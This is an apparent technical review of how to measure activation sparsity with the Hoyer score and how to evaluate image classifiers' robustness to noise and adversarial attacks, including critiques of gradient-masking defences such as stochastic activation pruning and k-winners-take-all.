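Batch normalization puts every channel on a common scale. It subtracts the channel's mean over images and locations, divides by the channel's standard deviation, then multiplies by one learned constant and adds another. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. At test time, the network uses fixed values stored during training.

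When batch normalization follows the ReLU, subtracting the mean makes the zeros nonzero. Suppose 4 of 64 channels are active at every location, each with a value of 1, and each channel is active at one location in 16. The Hoyer score across channels is 0.86. Each channel has a mean of 0.0625 and a standard deviation of about 0.24. If the learned constants are still at their usual starting values of 1 and 0, batch normalization turns every 1 into 3.87 and every 0 into −0.26. The score drops to 0.59, the effective number of active units rises from 4 to 15, and no zeros remain. Batch normalization also lowers the score of 64 random Gaussian activations after a ReLU, from 0.50 to 0.24, which is almost exactly what they would have scored without the ReLU.

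The score falls because H measures magnitudes from zero, and batch normalization shifts the outputs of silent units away from zero. The network is no less selective than before. At test time, batch normalization only multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another, and the next convolution could absorb both into its weights and biases, except at the padded edges of the image. A unit that the ReLU has silenced still sends a constant to the next layer, so it still passes on no noise.

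This can distort a comparison between architectures. Cekic and colleagues replaced the first six blocks of VGG-16 with blocks that end in a threshold, which sets weak activations to exactly zero. The baseline blocks end in batch normalization. Suppose both networks had 4 of 64 channels active at each location. Measured at the end of the block, the baseline would score 0.59 and the redesigned network 0.86, entirely because of where the activations were measured. Their paper reports sparser activations in all six blocks but does not state where in the baseline block the activations were measured, so it is hard to know how much of the reported gap comes from the new design. The position of the hook in their published code would show which point they used.

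In a later paper from the same research group, *Improving Robustness via Tilted Exponential Layer*, Puranik, Beirami and colleagues (2024) deal with the problem directly. They replaced VGG-16's first layer with one that makes the channels compete at each location and then applies a threshold. They noted that batch normalization makes the baseline's output completely non-sparse, so they measured the baseline's sparsity straight after the ReLU and their own layer's after the threshold. This counts all the baseline's zeros, so batch normalization can't explain the difference they found.

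Many networks put batch normalization before the ReLU instead, including the wide residual networks that Khan and Stavness used for image classification. The ReLU's zeros then remain in the output, but batch normalization's learned constants affect how many there are. With an added constant of 0, the ReLU sets about half of each channel's weighted sums to zero. If training moves the constant to −1, only roughly 16% of the units are active, as in the case described earlier.

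Reading activations after the ReLU is the best default in both cases. But a later batch normalization may amplify some channels and shrink others, so the raw ReLU outputs may not reflect the proportions in which the next layer receives them. A researcher who cares about this can multiply each channel by its normalization factor and leave out the shift, so that zeros stay at zero.

### Which activations to group into one vector

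In VGG-16's first layer, which has 64 channels and 32 × 32 locations, there are four obvious ways to cut the activations into vectors.

| Vector | Entries | Number of scores | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| All channels at one location | 64 | 1,024 per image | Few features respond at that point |
| All locations of one channel | 1,024 | 64 per image | The feature appears in few places in the image |
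| The whole layer, flattened | 65,536 | 1 per image | A small share of all activations dominates |
| One unit over all images | Number of images | 1 per unit | The unit responds strongly to few images |

Scoring across channels gives channel sparsity, which shows how selective the code is at one point in the image. For example, if filters for vertical and horizontal edges are applied to the same 3 × 3 patch, the score is high if only one of them responds strongly. Scoring across locations gives spatial sparsity, which would be high for a channel that responds to a small object and low for one that responds to blue sky in a picture that is mostly sky.

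The flattened score suits questions about the layer as a whole, such as how much computation the zeros could save. Kurtz (2020) made activations sparser with a training penalty based on Hoyer's measure and a modified ReLU. Skipping computation on the zeros then made several image classifiers run more than twice as fast on ordinary processors.

Scoring one unit over many images gives what neuroscientists call lifetime sparseness. In a convolutional layer, a unit is one channel at one location, so each channel has 1,024 units. To measure how rarely a feature occurs anywhere in an image, it makes more sense to take the channel's largest activation in each image, then score those values over the dataset.

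Park also measured how selectively individual units respond to classes, using a different formula. It takes a unit's mean activation for each of the ten digits, subtracts the average of the other nine means from the largest, and divides the result by the sum of those two values. A unit that averages 0.9 on one digit and 0.1 on the others scores 0.8. This class selectivity differs from lifetime sparseness, because a unit that fires on very few images, spread evenly over all ten digits, would have a high Hoyer score across images but a class selectivity near zero.

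The vectors also differ greatly in length, which affects H because H fails the cloning test. Random ReLU activations score about 0.50 across 64 channels, 0.45 across 1,024 locations and 0.44 over the flattened layer. A channel score of 0.50 and a spatial score of 0.45 could therefore both come from random activations. For lifetime sparseness, the score depends on the number of images. A unit that responds equally to 10% of images and not at all to the rest scores 0.76 with 100 images and 0.69 with 10,000. The corrected version, 1 − cos θ, gives 0.68 in both cases.

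### Three arrays that the flattened score cannot tell apart

The three small arrays below each have four channels (rows) and four locations (columns). Each contains four active entries of equal strength.

```
               Diagonal       Row            Column
channel 1      1 0 0 0        1 1 1 1        1 0 0 0
channel 2      0 1 0 0        0 0 0 0        1 0 0 0
channel 3      0 0 1 0        0 0 0 0        1 0 0 0
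channel 4      0 0 0 1        0 0 0 0        1 0 0 0
```

In the diagonal array, a different channel is active at each location, as if the image contained four different features in four places. In the row array, a single channel is active at every location. In the column array, all channels are active at the same location and none are active elsewhere.

Each array flattens to a vector of 16 entries, 4 of them equally active, so the L1/L2 ratio is √4 = 2 and H = (4 − 2) / (4 − 1) = 0.67. For a vector of four entries, H is 2 minus this ratio, which gives the other scores. The averages in the second and third rows of the table exclude all-zero vectors.

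| Procedure | Diagonal | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatten, then score | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Score across channels, then average over locations | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score across locations, then average over channels | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average activations over locations, then score across channels | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average activations over channels, then score across locations | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The flattened score is the same because it mixes two things: how activity is spread over channels at each location, and how it is spread over locations. The mixture has an exact form. The L1 norm of the whole layer is the sum of the L1 norms at the separate locations, and each of these is √C × cos θ × L2, where C is the number of channels and θ and L2 belong to that location. Dividing by the layer's own L2 norm and by the square root of its number of entries gives

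cos θ (whole layer) = cos φ × (average of cos θ over locations, weighted by L2 norm).

Here φ is the angle for the vector of L2 norms, one per location. cos φ is 1 when all locations are equally strong and gets smaller as the activity concentrates in a few of them. The product is 1 × 0.5 for the diagonal and row arrays and 0.5 × 1 for the column array. A layer can therefore have a high flattened score because its channels are selective, because its activity is confined to a few locations, or through a combination of the two.

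### Averaging scores and averaging activations

The fourth procedure in the table differs from the second only in the order of its steps, but it gives the diagonal array a score of 0 instead of 1. Each of the four channels has a mean activation of 0.25 across locations, so the vector of means is perfectly even. The score correctly describes how the channels are used over the whole image, but it doesn't measure selectivity at a single location.

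Averaging non-negative activations before scoring them can't make a layer look sparser. The L1 norm of a sum of non-negative vectors equals the sum of their L1 norms, but the L2 norm of the sum is usually smaller than the sum of their L2 norms. The L1/L2 ratio of the average is therefore at least as large as the average of the individual ratios, weighted by L2 norm, so the score of the average is no higher than the average score with the same weights. For random activity averaged over many locations, the score falls almost to 0. With 64 channels of independent random ReLU activations, averaging over 1,024 locations lowers it from 0.50 to nearly 0.

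Many image classifiers themselves average each channel over all locations just before the final layer, so activations read after that point can't be used to measure sparsity at a location. Max pooling, which VGG-16 uses to shrink its grids, keeps the largest value of each channel in every 2 × 2 patch. If the four locations of the diagonal array form one such patch, pooling merges them into a single location where all four channels are active, and the channel score again drops from 1 to 0.

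Rescaling the L1/L2 ratio to H, by contrast, can be done before or after averaging, because the conversion is linear for a fixed number of channels. For example, a layer of four channels might have a ratio of 1 at one location and 2 at another. Averaging first gives a ratio of 1.5, which converts to H = 0.5. Converting first gives scores of 1 and 0, which also average to 0.5. The order does matter for the effective number, which is the square of the ratio. Its values at these two locations are 1 and 4, and their average of 2.5 converts to an H of 0.42.

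A plain average also gives every location the same weight, however faint its activity, which can matter in images with large blank areas. If half of the locations have strong activity and score 0.9, and the other half have a tenth of the L2 norm and score 0.4, the plain average is 0.65. Weighting by L2 norm gives 0.85. The plain average measures sparsity at typical places in the image, while the weighted one measures it where most of the activity is. Both can be correct, but a paper needs to specify which one it uses.

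### Silent locations and channels

The column array has three locations where every channel is zero, so H is undefined there. If we leave them out, the average channel score is 0, based on the one remaining location. If we score them as perfectly sparse, the average is 0.75. If the code adds a tiny constant to the denominator, each all-zero location scores 2 and the average is 1.5. This artefact is larger for short vectors.

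Leaving them out is the safest default, but it creates two further problems. One is that the result depends on the order of averaging over images. Suppose the diagonal array is one image and the column array is another. Averaging within each image and then between images gives each image equal weight, so the result is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Pooling all the valid locations gives four scores of 1 and one of 0, which average 0.8, because the image with more active locations counts for more.

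The other problem is that when two networks are compared, their averages may cover different locations. A network with thresholds may be silent at many locations where a baseline network is weakly active, so only the baseline's average includes those locations, where its responses are faintest and possibly least selective. It helps to report each network's share of silent locations and to repeat the comparison using only locations where both respond. Weighting by L2 norm also avoids the problem, since a silent location has zero weight.

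The procedure below follows these choices, with a plain average.

```
a = |activations|        # images × channels × height × width
a = reshape a to images × channels × locations

hoyer(v, axis):
    n  = number of entries along axis
    L1 = sum of v along axis
    L2 = square root of the sum of v² along axis
    return (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1), or "missing" where L2 = 0

channel  = hoyer(a, channels)     # one score per image and location
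spatial  = hoyer(a, locations)    # one score per image and channel
lifetime = hoyer(a, images)       # one score per channel and location

per_image = mean of channel over locations, skipping missing
result    = mean of per_image over images, skipping missing
silent    = share of missing entries in channel
```

The flattened score is calculated by reshaping the array to images × (channels · locations) and applying the same function along the second axis. The per-image values are worth keeping because neighbouring locations are computed from overlapping patches and so are not independent measurements.

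### How published studies have done it

| Study | Layer | Vector | Summary | Published scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cekic and colleagues | First six blocks of VGG-16 | Channels at one location | Mean over locations | Rescaled L1/L2 ratio, lower is sparser |
| Puranik and colleagues | First layer of VGG-16 | Whole layer, one location, or one channel | Histograms from 1,000 images | Active fraction, lower is sparser |
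| Khan and Stavness | 512 ReLU units | All units | Mean over test images | H |
| Park | 256 sigmoid units | All units | Mean over test images | H |

Cekic and colleagues average the L1/L2 ratio over locations and then normalize it. Normalizing first would give the same result, since both plausible formulas for the normalization are linear. The paper doesn't explain how silent locations enter the average. To convert the plotted values to exact Hoyer scores, a reader would need to check the code repository named in the paper for how it handles those locations and which formula it uses.

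Scoring across channels suits their design, because the design itself determines much of the spatial sparsity. A separate threshold for each channel and image keeps the strongest 20% of that channel's activations. In the first block, each channel can therefore be active at no more than about 205 of the 1,024 locations, which guarantees a spatial score of at least 0.57 regardless of what the network has learned. Channel sparsity has no such guaranteed minimum, since all 64 channels could keep the same 205 locations.

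Divisive normalization, another step in their blocks, lets strong activity suppress weak activity by dividing the activations at each location by a number that depends on their mean. All channels at a location share the same divisor, so this step on its own leaves the channel score unchanged. It does change how locations compare with each other. With the paper's settings, a location with a tenth of the peak mean activity ends up at about half of the peak, so activity is more even across the image until the threshold removes the weaker part. Any direct effect on the plotted score must come from the threshold or from how the whole design alters training.

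Puranik and colleagues count the activations above a small cutoff instead of using the Hoyer score. They count over the whole layer, over the channels at each location, and over the locations of each filter. They divide each count by the number of entries to get an active fraction, and their histograms of these fractions show that their layer is sparser than the baseline. Counting avoids the problem of silent vectors, because their active fraction is 0%.

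All three histograms for a network must have the same mean, because each divides up the same total number of active entries. For the diagonal, row and column arrays, that mean is 25%, and only the spread differs. In the row array, every location has a quarter of its channels active, while one channel is active everywhere and three are never active. In the column array, every channel is active at a quarter of the locations, while one location has all its channels active and three have none. The average active fraction would hide these differences, so the histograms are the useful part of the analysis.

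Fully connected layers, in which every unit receives the entire input, have no spatial locations, so there is mostly just one vector to score. Khan and Stavness trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on the MNIST handwritten digits. They scored its 512 hidden units for each test image and tracked the average score during training. Park did the same for a digit classifier with 256 hidden units, using all 10,000 test images after each of 30 passes through the training data. Averaging the activations over images before scoring would instead have measured how evenly each network used its units across the whole dataset, and a network that used a different small group of units for each digit could have scored close to zero.

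## Measuring robustness to noise and to attack

Most robustness figures are accuracies, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after they have been altered. Random noise and everyday corruptions test typical conditions, while attacks test the worst case within a limit on how much the image may change. Random tests can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may well find it.

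### Accuracy under noise and common corruptions

To measure noise robustness, one adds an independent Gaussian random number to every input value, classifies the noisy images, and repeats this at several noise levels. How strong the noise is at a given standard deviation depends on the range of pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. It also matters whether the network was trained on noisy images, since that training prepares it for this test.

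CIFAR-10-C, a standard benchmark, applies 19 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, including noise, blur, fog and altered contrast, at five severities each. Papers usually report average accuracy across the 95 corrupted test sets, which can hide trade-offs. Puranik and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on Gaussian noise or adversarial examples improved accuracy on blur and other kinds of noise but reduced it on fog and contrast. If a network gains 20 points on each of the four noise corruptions and loses 5 on each of the other 15, its average still rises by 0.3 points. Tests of sparse networks should therefore report accuracy separately for each group of corruptions, particularly if the argument for sparsity is that silent units block noise.

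### Accuracy under attack

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), is the step-by-step search that adversarial training uses to perturb its training images. It follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. Under an L∞ budget, each step is

x ← clip( x + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x) ),

where α is the step size and "clip" enforces the budget. This is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights. A black-box attacker doesn't, and either queries the network or builds the perturbation on a different network and hopes that it transfers.

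The accuracy that remains under attack, called robust accuracy, is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because an attack can miss harmful perturbations within the budget.

AutoAttack reduces this problem by running several attacks and counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) describes the set as several gradient-based attacks plus Square, which uses no gradients. The attacks have no settings to tune, which makes results from different papers easier to compare. But they are the same for every network, so they can miss a weakness specific to one design. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested with attacks adapted to them.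 They substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen and concluded that adapting attacks to a defence cannot be automated.

### The smallest perturbation that changes the answer

Instead of fixing the budget and measuring accuracy, one can measure how large a perturbation each image needs before the network gets it wrong. The attacks of Carlini and Wagner do this by maximising

L(x′, y) − λ × ‖x′ − x‖,

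which rewards a high loss and penalises distance from the original image. A search over λ then finds the balance that gives the smallest successful change. Papers usually report the mean or median over images.

Averaging the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image avoids an arbitrary choice of ε, but a single average loses information. Suppose half of network A's images need a change of 0.2/255 and the other half need 8/255, while all of network B's need 4/255. A has the slightly higher mean, 4.1/255, but at a budget of 2/255 its accuracy is 50% and B's is 100%. At 6/255, A's accuracy is still 50% and B's is 0%. Plotting accuracy against the budget shows these differences.

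Papers also differ in how they treat images that the network already gets wrong. Counting their distance as zero lowers the mean. Leaving them out can make a less accurate network look more robust, because its average then covers only the images that are easy for it. An attack that searches badly overestimates the distance, just as it overestimates robust accuracy.

These measures provide little information about robustness to changes outside the chosen norm. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded attacks a highly limited model of real threats, but add that a network that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

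### Budgets and clean accuracy

The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, often written as 0.031. Cekic and colleagues used 2/255, a quarter of that.

Attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 are much harder to withstand than attacks at milder budgets. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary network with 89.8% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 66.3% at 1/255, 50.1% at 2/255 and 31.0% at 4/255. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019), another ordinary network fell from 92.9% to 0.0% at 0.031, or about 8/255. A mild budget is useful for comparing networks without adversarial training, since they would probably all score close to zero at 8/255, but it doesn't show that a network is robust by the usual standard.

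Adversarially trained networks give a sense of how much accuracy is achievable under attack. At a perturbation size of 0.031, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) measured 47% accuracy for the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the three adversarially trained ReLU networks that Xiao and colleagues tested kept between 41.6% and 49.8%. Later methods do better. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) reports raising the robust accuracy of a published CIFAR-10 model from 60.04% to 62.76% by adding a function that sets some values to zero. The sparse network of Cekic and colleagues, which was not adversarially trained, keeps 21.5% at the much smaller perturbation size of 2/255.

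A robust accuracy also needs the clean accuracy beside it. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image has 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes, and no attack can lower it. Less extreme cases are common. Two of the ReLU networks in the comparison by Xiao and colleagues had these results:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
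| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | 52% |
| TRADES, a variant of it | 79.7% | 49.8% | 62% |

TRADES gains about six points of accuracy under attack and loses about four on clean images. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often one expects attacks. The same question arises if a sparse network loses clean accuracy, but readers can't see that loss if a paper reports only accuracy under attack.

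### The signal-to-noise ratio of a layer

Accuracy describes the whole network, whereas a Hoyer score describes one layer. Cekic and colleagues also measured robustness layer by layer, with a ratio borrowed from wireless communication. Let f(x) be the activations for a clean image x, and f(x + w) those for the same image with noise w. The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB) is

SNR = 10 × log₁₀( mean over images of ‖f(x)‖² / ‖f(x + w) − f(x)‖² ),

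where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm. If the squared norm of the clean activations is 10 and that of the change is 0.1, the ratio is 100 and the SNR is 20 dB. If 10 and 0.1 are the norms before squaring, the ratio is 10,000 and the SNR is 40 dB. The two are easy to confuse, and Cekic and colleagues' own figure caption describes a ratio of plain norms while their formula squares them.

Because the formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, a few images that noise hardly affects can dominate the result. For two images with ratios of 1,000 and 1, the SNR is 27 dB. Converting each ratio to decibels before averaging would give 15 dB.

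A more serious problem is that thresholding can raise the SNR while removing information the network needs. Suppose one unit in a layer responds strongly to any animal, a second responds weakly to cats, and a third responds weakly to dogs. A threshold sets everything below 2 to zero.

| | Cat, clean | Cat, noisy | Dog, clean | SNR for the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threshold | [10, 1, 0, 0] | [10.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3] | [10, 0, 1, 0] | 25.6 dB |
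| After the threshold | [10, 0, 0, 0] | [10.1, 0, 0, 0] | [10, 0, 0, 0] | 40 dB |

Before thresholding, the cat unit is still stronger than the dog unit on the noisy image, so a later layer can get the answer right. After thresholding, the SNR is 14 dB higher and the Hoyer score is 1, but the activations for cats and dogs are identical. The SNR counts every change in the activations the same way, but the final answer may depend on a few small ones. Puranik and colleagues acknowledge the same trade-off in their layer, where suppressing weak activations more strongly makes the layer less sensitive to perturbations but may lose too much information.

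Thresholding can also lower the SNR. If noise moves a unit from 2.05, just above the threshold, to 1.95, just below it, the unit is set to zero and a change of 0.1 becomes a change of 2.05. So the SNR shows where in a network noise grows or shrinks, but only accuracy shows whether that helped. Cekic and colleagues reported both, and in their network accuracy under noise rose too.

### Gradient masking

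Attacks that follow gradients fail when the gradients are misleading, even if many harmful perturbations exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They distinguish gradients that are missing or wrong because an operation is not smooth, gradients that vary randomly between runs, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations.

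Sparse networks are especially prone to this problem because making activations sparse usually means selecting which units stay active, and that selection is often abrupt, random or both. Two defences show what can go wrong.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon and colleagues took a trained network and randomly silenced units each time it ran, favouring the strong ones for survival. In each layer, the method draws units r times with replacement, and the probability of drawing unit j is its share of the summed activity:

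pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|.

Unit j survives if the method draws it at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r. The method divides each surviving activation by this probability to keep its average unchanged. With activations [3, 1, 0, 0] and four draws, the stronger unit survives 99.6% of the time and the weaker one 68% of the time. When the weaker unit survives, its activation becomes 1.46.

They tested ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a multi-step attack. To attack the pruned network directly, they averaged the gradient over ten random runs at each step. They also computed perturbations using the undefended network and tested them on the pruned one.

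| Budget, in steps of 255 | Undefended network | Pruned, attacked directly | Pruned, attacked through the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

The fourth column gives reason to doubt the large gain in robustness that the third appears to show. An attacker with full access to the pruned network should do at least as well as one who uses a different network, but here did much worse. Dhillon and colleagues say this is because the attack on the pruned network was noisier and took more computation. Their explanation is fair, but it means that the 76.7% partly measures the attacker's difficulty with gradients.

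Athalye and colleagues then reported 0% accuracy for the method at 0.031. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explains that this result rested on a mistake. The original method averages its output over many random runs. Carlini's re-implementation left out the averaging, so he had to double the number of draws to recover the clean accuracy of about 83%, and the extra draws weakened the defence. The published attack mostly failed against a correct version. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it made the network output a particular wrong class in fewer than half of cases.

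Perturbations built on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time at the same task. This led Dhillon and Carlini to run the image forward through the pruned network but compute the gradient as if there were no pruning. This technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replaces an awkward operation with a smooth one in the gradient calculation only. Accuracy fell to 0.1% at a budget of 0.031. This is twice the largest budget in the table, so the result does not directly contradict the 76.7%, but it shows that pruning gives no robustness at the usual budget. The first refutation reached the right conclusion despite getting details wrong, and the error was found only because both teams had released their code.

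### k-winners-take-all

Xiao and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. They flattened each layer's activations into one vector and set k to a fixed fraction γ of its length. With γ = 0.1 and 65,536 activations, at most 6,553 are nonzero, so the Hoyer score of the flattened vector is at least 0.69, compared with 0.44 for random ReLU activations.

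The function is discontinuous. With k = 1, the activations [2.00, 1.99] become [2.00, 0], but a shift of 0.01 in each can turn them into [0, 2.00]. Such jumps occur throughout the network, so the gradient at an image is a poor predictor of what happens a short distance away. Xiao and colleagues intended this, because they wanted adversarial examples that were "evasive rather than eliminated". They argued that no smooth approximation would work well enough to undo the effect.

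They tested ResNet-18, a larger network in the same family as ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked the released networks with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Claimed accuracy under attack | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| k-winners, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
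| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| k-winners, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues quote the last claim as 50.0%.)

They first ran PGD for 400 steps, instead of the 20 to 40 used in the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss near clean images and found the reason, which was that the loss stayed flat and then jumped, even for changes of less than 0.1%. To smooth out the jumps and find the overall slope, they averaged the local gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image, and 100 steps of this attack were enough.

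The result for the adversarially trained network is more troubling, since adversarial training without k-winners had given 43.6%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adding k-winners made adversarial training worse. Adversarial training depends on finding strong attacks as the network trains, and masked gradients prevent that too.

As Xiao and colleagues lowered γ from 0.2 towards 0.1, making the activations sparser, accuracy under PGD rose while clean accuracy barely changed. Below about 0.1, both fell sharply. A researcher who plotted the Hoyer score against robust accuracy for γ between 0.1 and 0.2 would have found a clear positive relationship. But according to their theory, a smaller γ makes the jumps larger, so the relationship could come entirely from attacks getting worse at finding errors.

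### Checks for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single large step does more damage than many small ones.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- With an unlimited budget, the attack still leaves some accuracy.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't lower accuracy.

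*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that running an attack for longer should make it more successful.

Any of these signs is a reason to distrust the reported accuracy, but their absence is little evidence that it is right. Xiao and colleagues tested a black-box attack using perturbations from a different network, which left 62.6% accuracy, compared with 13.3% under PGD. The higher figure is limited evidence of robustness because transferred perturbations are often weak. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best typically succeed less than half the time. Attacks that query the network itself are a better test. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) likewise criticises the original evaluation for omitting an attacker who can query the network and has the training data.

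*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations. It shows none of the five signs but still relies on masking. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, an adversarially trained network kept 50.9% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, and adding noise to the weights raised this to 60.6%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise.

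For a sparse network, the most informative checks target the step that makes it sparse. One can compute gradients as if that step were smooth or absent, average them over nearby images, and average over random draws if the selection is random. Another useful check is to attack the same network with the sparsifying step removed, then test the resulting perturbations on the original network. This check revealed the weakness of stochastic activation pruning.

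Cekic and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks were no more effective than gradient-based ones, and concluded that gradient masking doesn't explain their results. This is stronger evidence than a transfer test. But their blocks also end in a threshold that switches units on and off abruptly, and they don't report an attack that smooths the threshold or skips it in the gradient calculation. Until someone runs one, their accuracies under attack are best read as upper bounds. Their accuracy under Gaussian noise doesn't have this problem, because measuring it involves no gradients.

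## Testing whether sparsity and robustness move together

Once each network has a sparsity score for some layer and an accuracy on noisy or attacked images, one can check whether the two rise together. Most of the work lies in making sure that the networks differ in sparsity and in little else. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the unit of analysis: networks, layers or inputs.
2. Fix the layer, the slice (channels, locations or the flattened layer) and the robustness test before looking at any results.
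3. Train networks at several levels of sparsity, including a level with no added pressure towards it.
4. Keep the architecture, the data and the training schedule the same throughout.
5. Repeat each level with several random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training images.
6. Plot robustness against the Hoyer score, and only then compute a correlation.

### Networks, layers or inputs

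One can compare trained networks, using one Hoyer score and one robust accuracy for each, to see whether sparser networks are more robust. One can also compare layers, using a Hoyer score and a signal-to-noise ratio for each, to see whether noise shrinks more in sparser layers. A third option is to compare images within a single network, using each image's Hoyer score and the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer.

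A result that holds across images need not hold across networks. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, discuss associations that reverse between a population and its subgroups, and argue that such reversals are most likely when people draw conclusions across levels. For example, images with plain backgrounds might activate few units and also be easy to classify. Every network would then be harder to fool on images that activate it sparsely, even if sparser networks were no more robust than denser ones.

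The choice also determines the sample size. A comparison across six networks has a sample size of six, even if each network is tested on 10,000 images. Treating the layers of one network as separate cases doesn't help much, because each layer takes its input from the one before, and width often changes with depth.

Fixing the layer in advance matters because there are many to choose from. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, and scoring each in three ways (across channels, across locations and flattened) gives 39 possible correlations with robustness. Even if sparsity and robustness were unrelated, about two of the 39 would pass the usual 5% significance test.

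### Ways to change sparsity

Networks collected from different papers differ in many ways besides sparsity, so it is better to train networks and vary their sparsity deliberately. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) distinguishes sparsity produced by the activation rule, such as a threshold or k-winners-take-all, from sparsity as an explicit training objective.

For robustness tests, a training objective that encourages sparsity is safer than a hard threshold, which can cause gradient masking. With an objective, the finished network still has ordinary ReLUs, so attacks use the same kind of gradients at every level of sparsity. Thresholds also make training harder. According to *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026), the jump in FATReLU, a ReLU with a raised cutoff, hinders training from scratch.

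The simplest objective adds the L1 norm of the activations to the training loss. But a ReLU network can lower this penalty without becoming sparser, by dividing all of a layer's activations by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten. The L1/L2 ratio ignores overall scale, so this rescaling doesn't lower it. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a review, reports that an L1 penalty on activations increased sparsity by up to 60% in several image classifiers, and that Kurtz's Hoyer penalty then gave higher sparsity with less loss of accuracy.

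### The gradient of the Hoyer penalty

Take a vector of non-negative activations and increase one entry, xⱼ, by a tiny amount. L1 grows by the same amount, and L2 grows by xⱼ/L2 times that amount. The quotient rule gives the gradient of the ratio:

∂(L1/L2)/∂xⱼ = 1/L2 − L1 × xⱼ/L2³ = (L1/L2³) × (L2²/L1 − xⱼ).

The factor in front is positive, so the gradient's sign depends on whether xⱼ is below or above L2²/L1. Training lowers a penalty by moving each entry against its gradient, so entries below L2²/L1 shrink and entries above it grow.

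For [3, 1, 0, 0], L1 is 4 and L2² is 10, so the turning point is 10/4 = 2.5. The gradient is −0.06 for the entry of 3 and +0.19 for the entry of 1. A step of size 1 against the gradient gives [3.06, 0.81, 0, 0], and H rises from 0.74 to 0.78. The L2 norm barely changes because the gradient is at right angles to the vector (3 × −0.063 + 1 × 0.190 = 0). An L1 penalty would push both entries down at the same rate.

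The turning point is the average of the activations, weighted by their size. It changes during training, and after the step above it is 2.59. If two units have equal activations and the rest are zero, as in [2, 2, 0, 0], both are at the turning point and the penalty changes neither. If they differ even slightly, the penalty widens the difference.

Yang and colleagues penalised weights using the square of the ratio. Squaring multiplies the gradient by twice the ratio, which leaves the turning point unchanged. With either form, training minimises the penalty together with the ordinary loss, and a coefficient sets the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

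When the penalty acts on the outputs of ReLUs, no gradient passes through a unit that outputs zero for the current image. The penalty can help to bring a unit's output to zero, but for that image it doesn't push the unit's weighted sum any further below zero. This matters for robustness because noise is less likely to reactivate a unit whose weighted sum is further below zero.

### Hoyer penalties in practice

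*Hoyer regularizer is all you need for ultra low-latency spiking neural networks* adds the squared Hoyer ratio of each hidden layer's membrane potentials to the training loss and sets the firing threshold at this penalty's turning point, computed after clipping extreme potentials. When only one potential varies, the turning point is a maximum of the penalty, not a minimum as the paper says, so potentials move away from it in both directions. With fewer potentials close to the threshold, small disturbances should flip fewer spikes.

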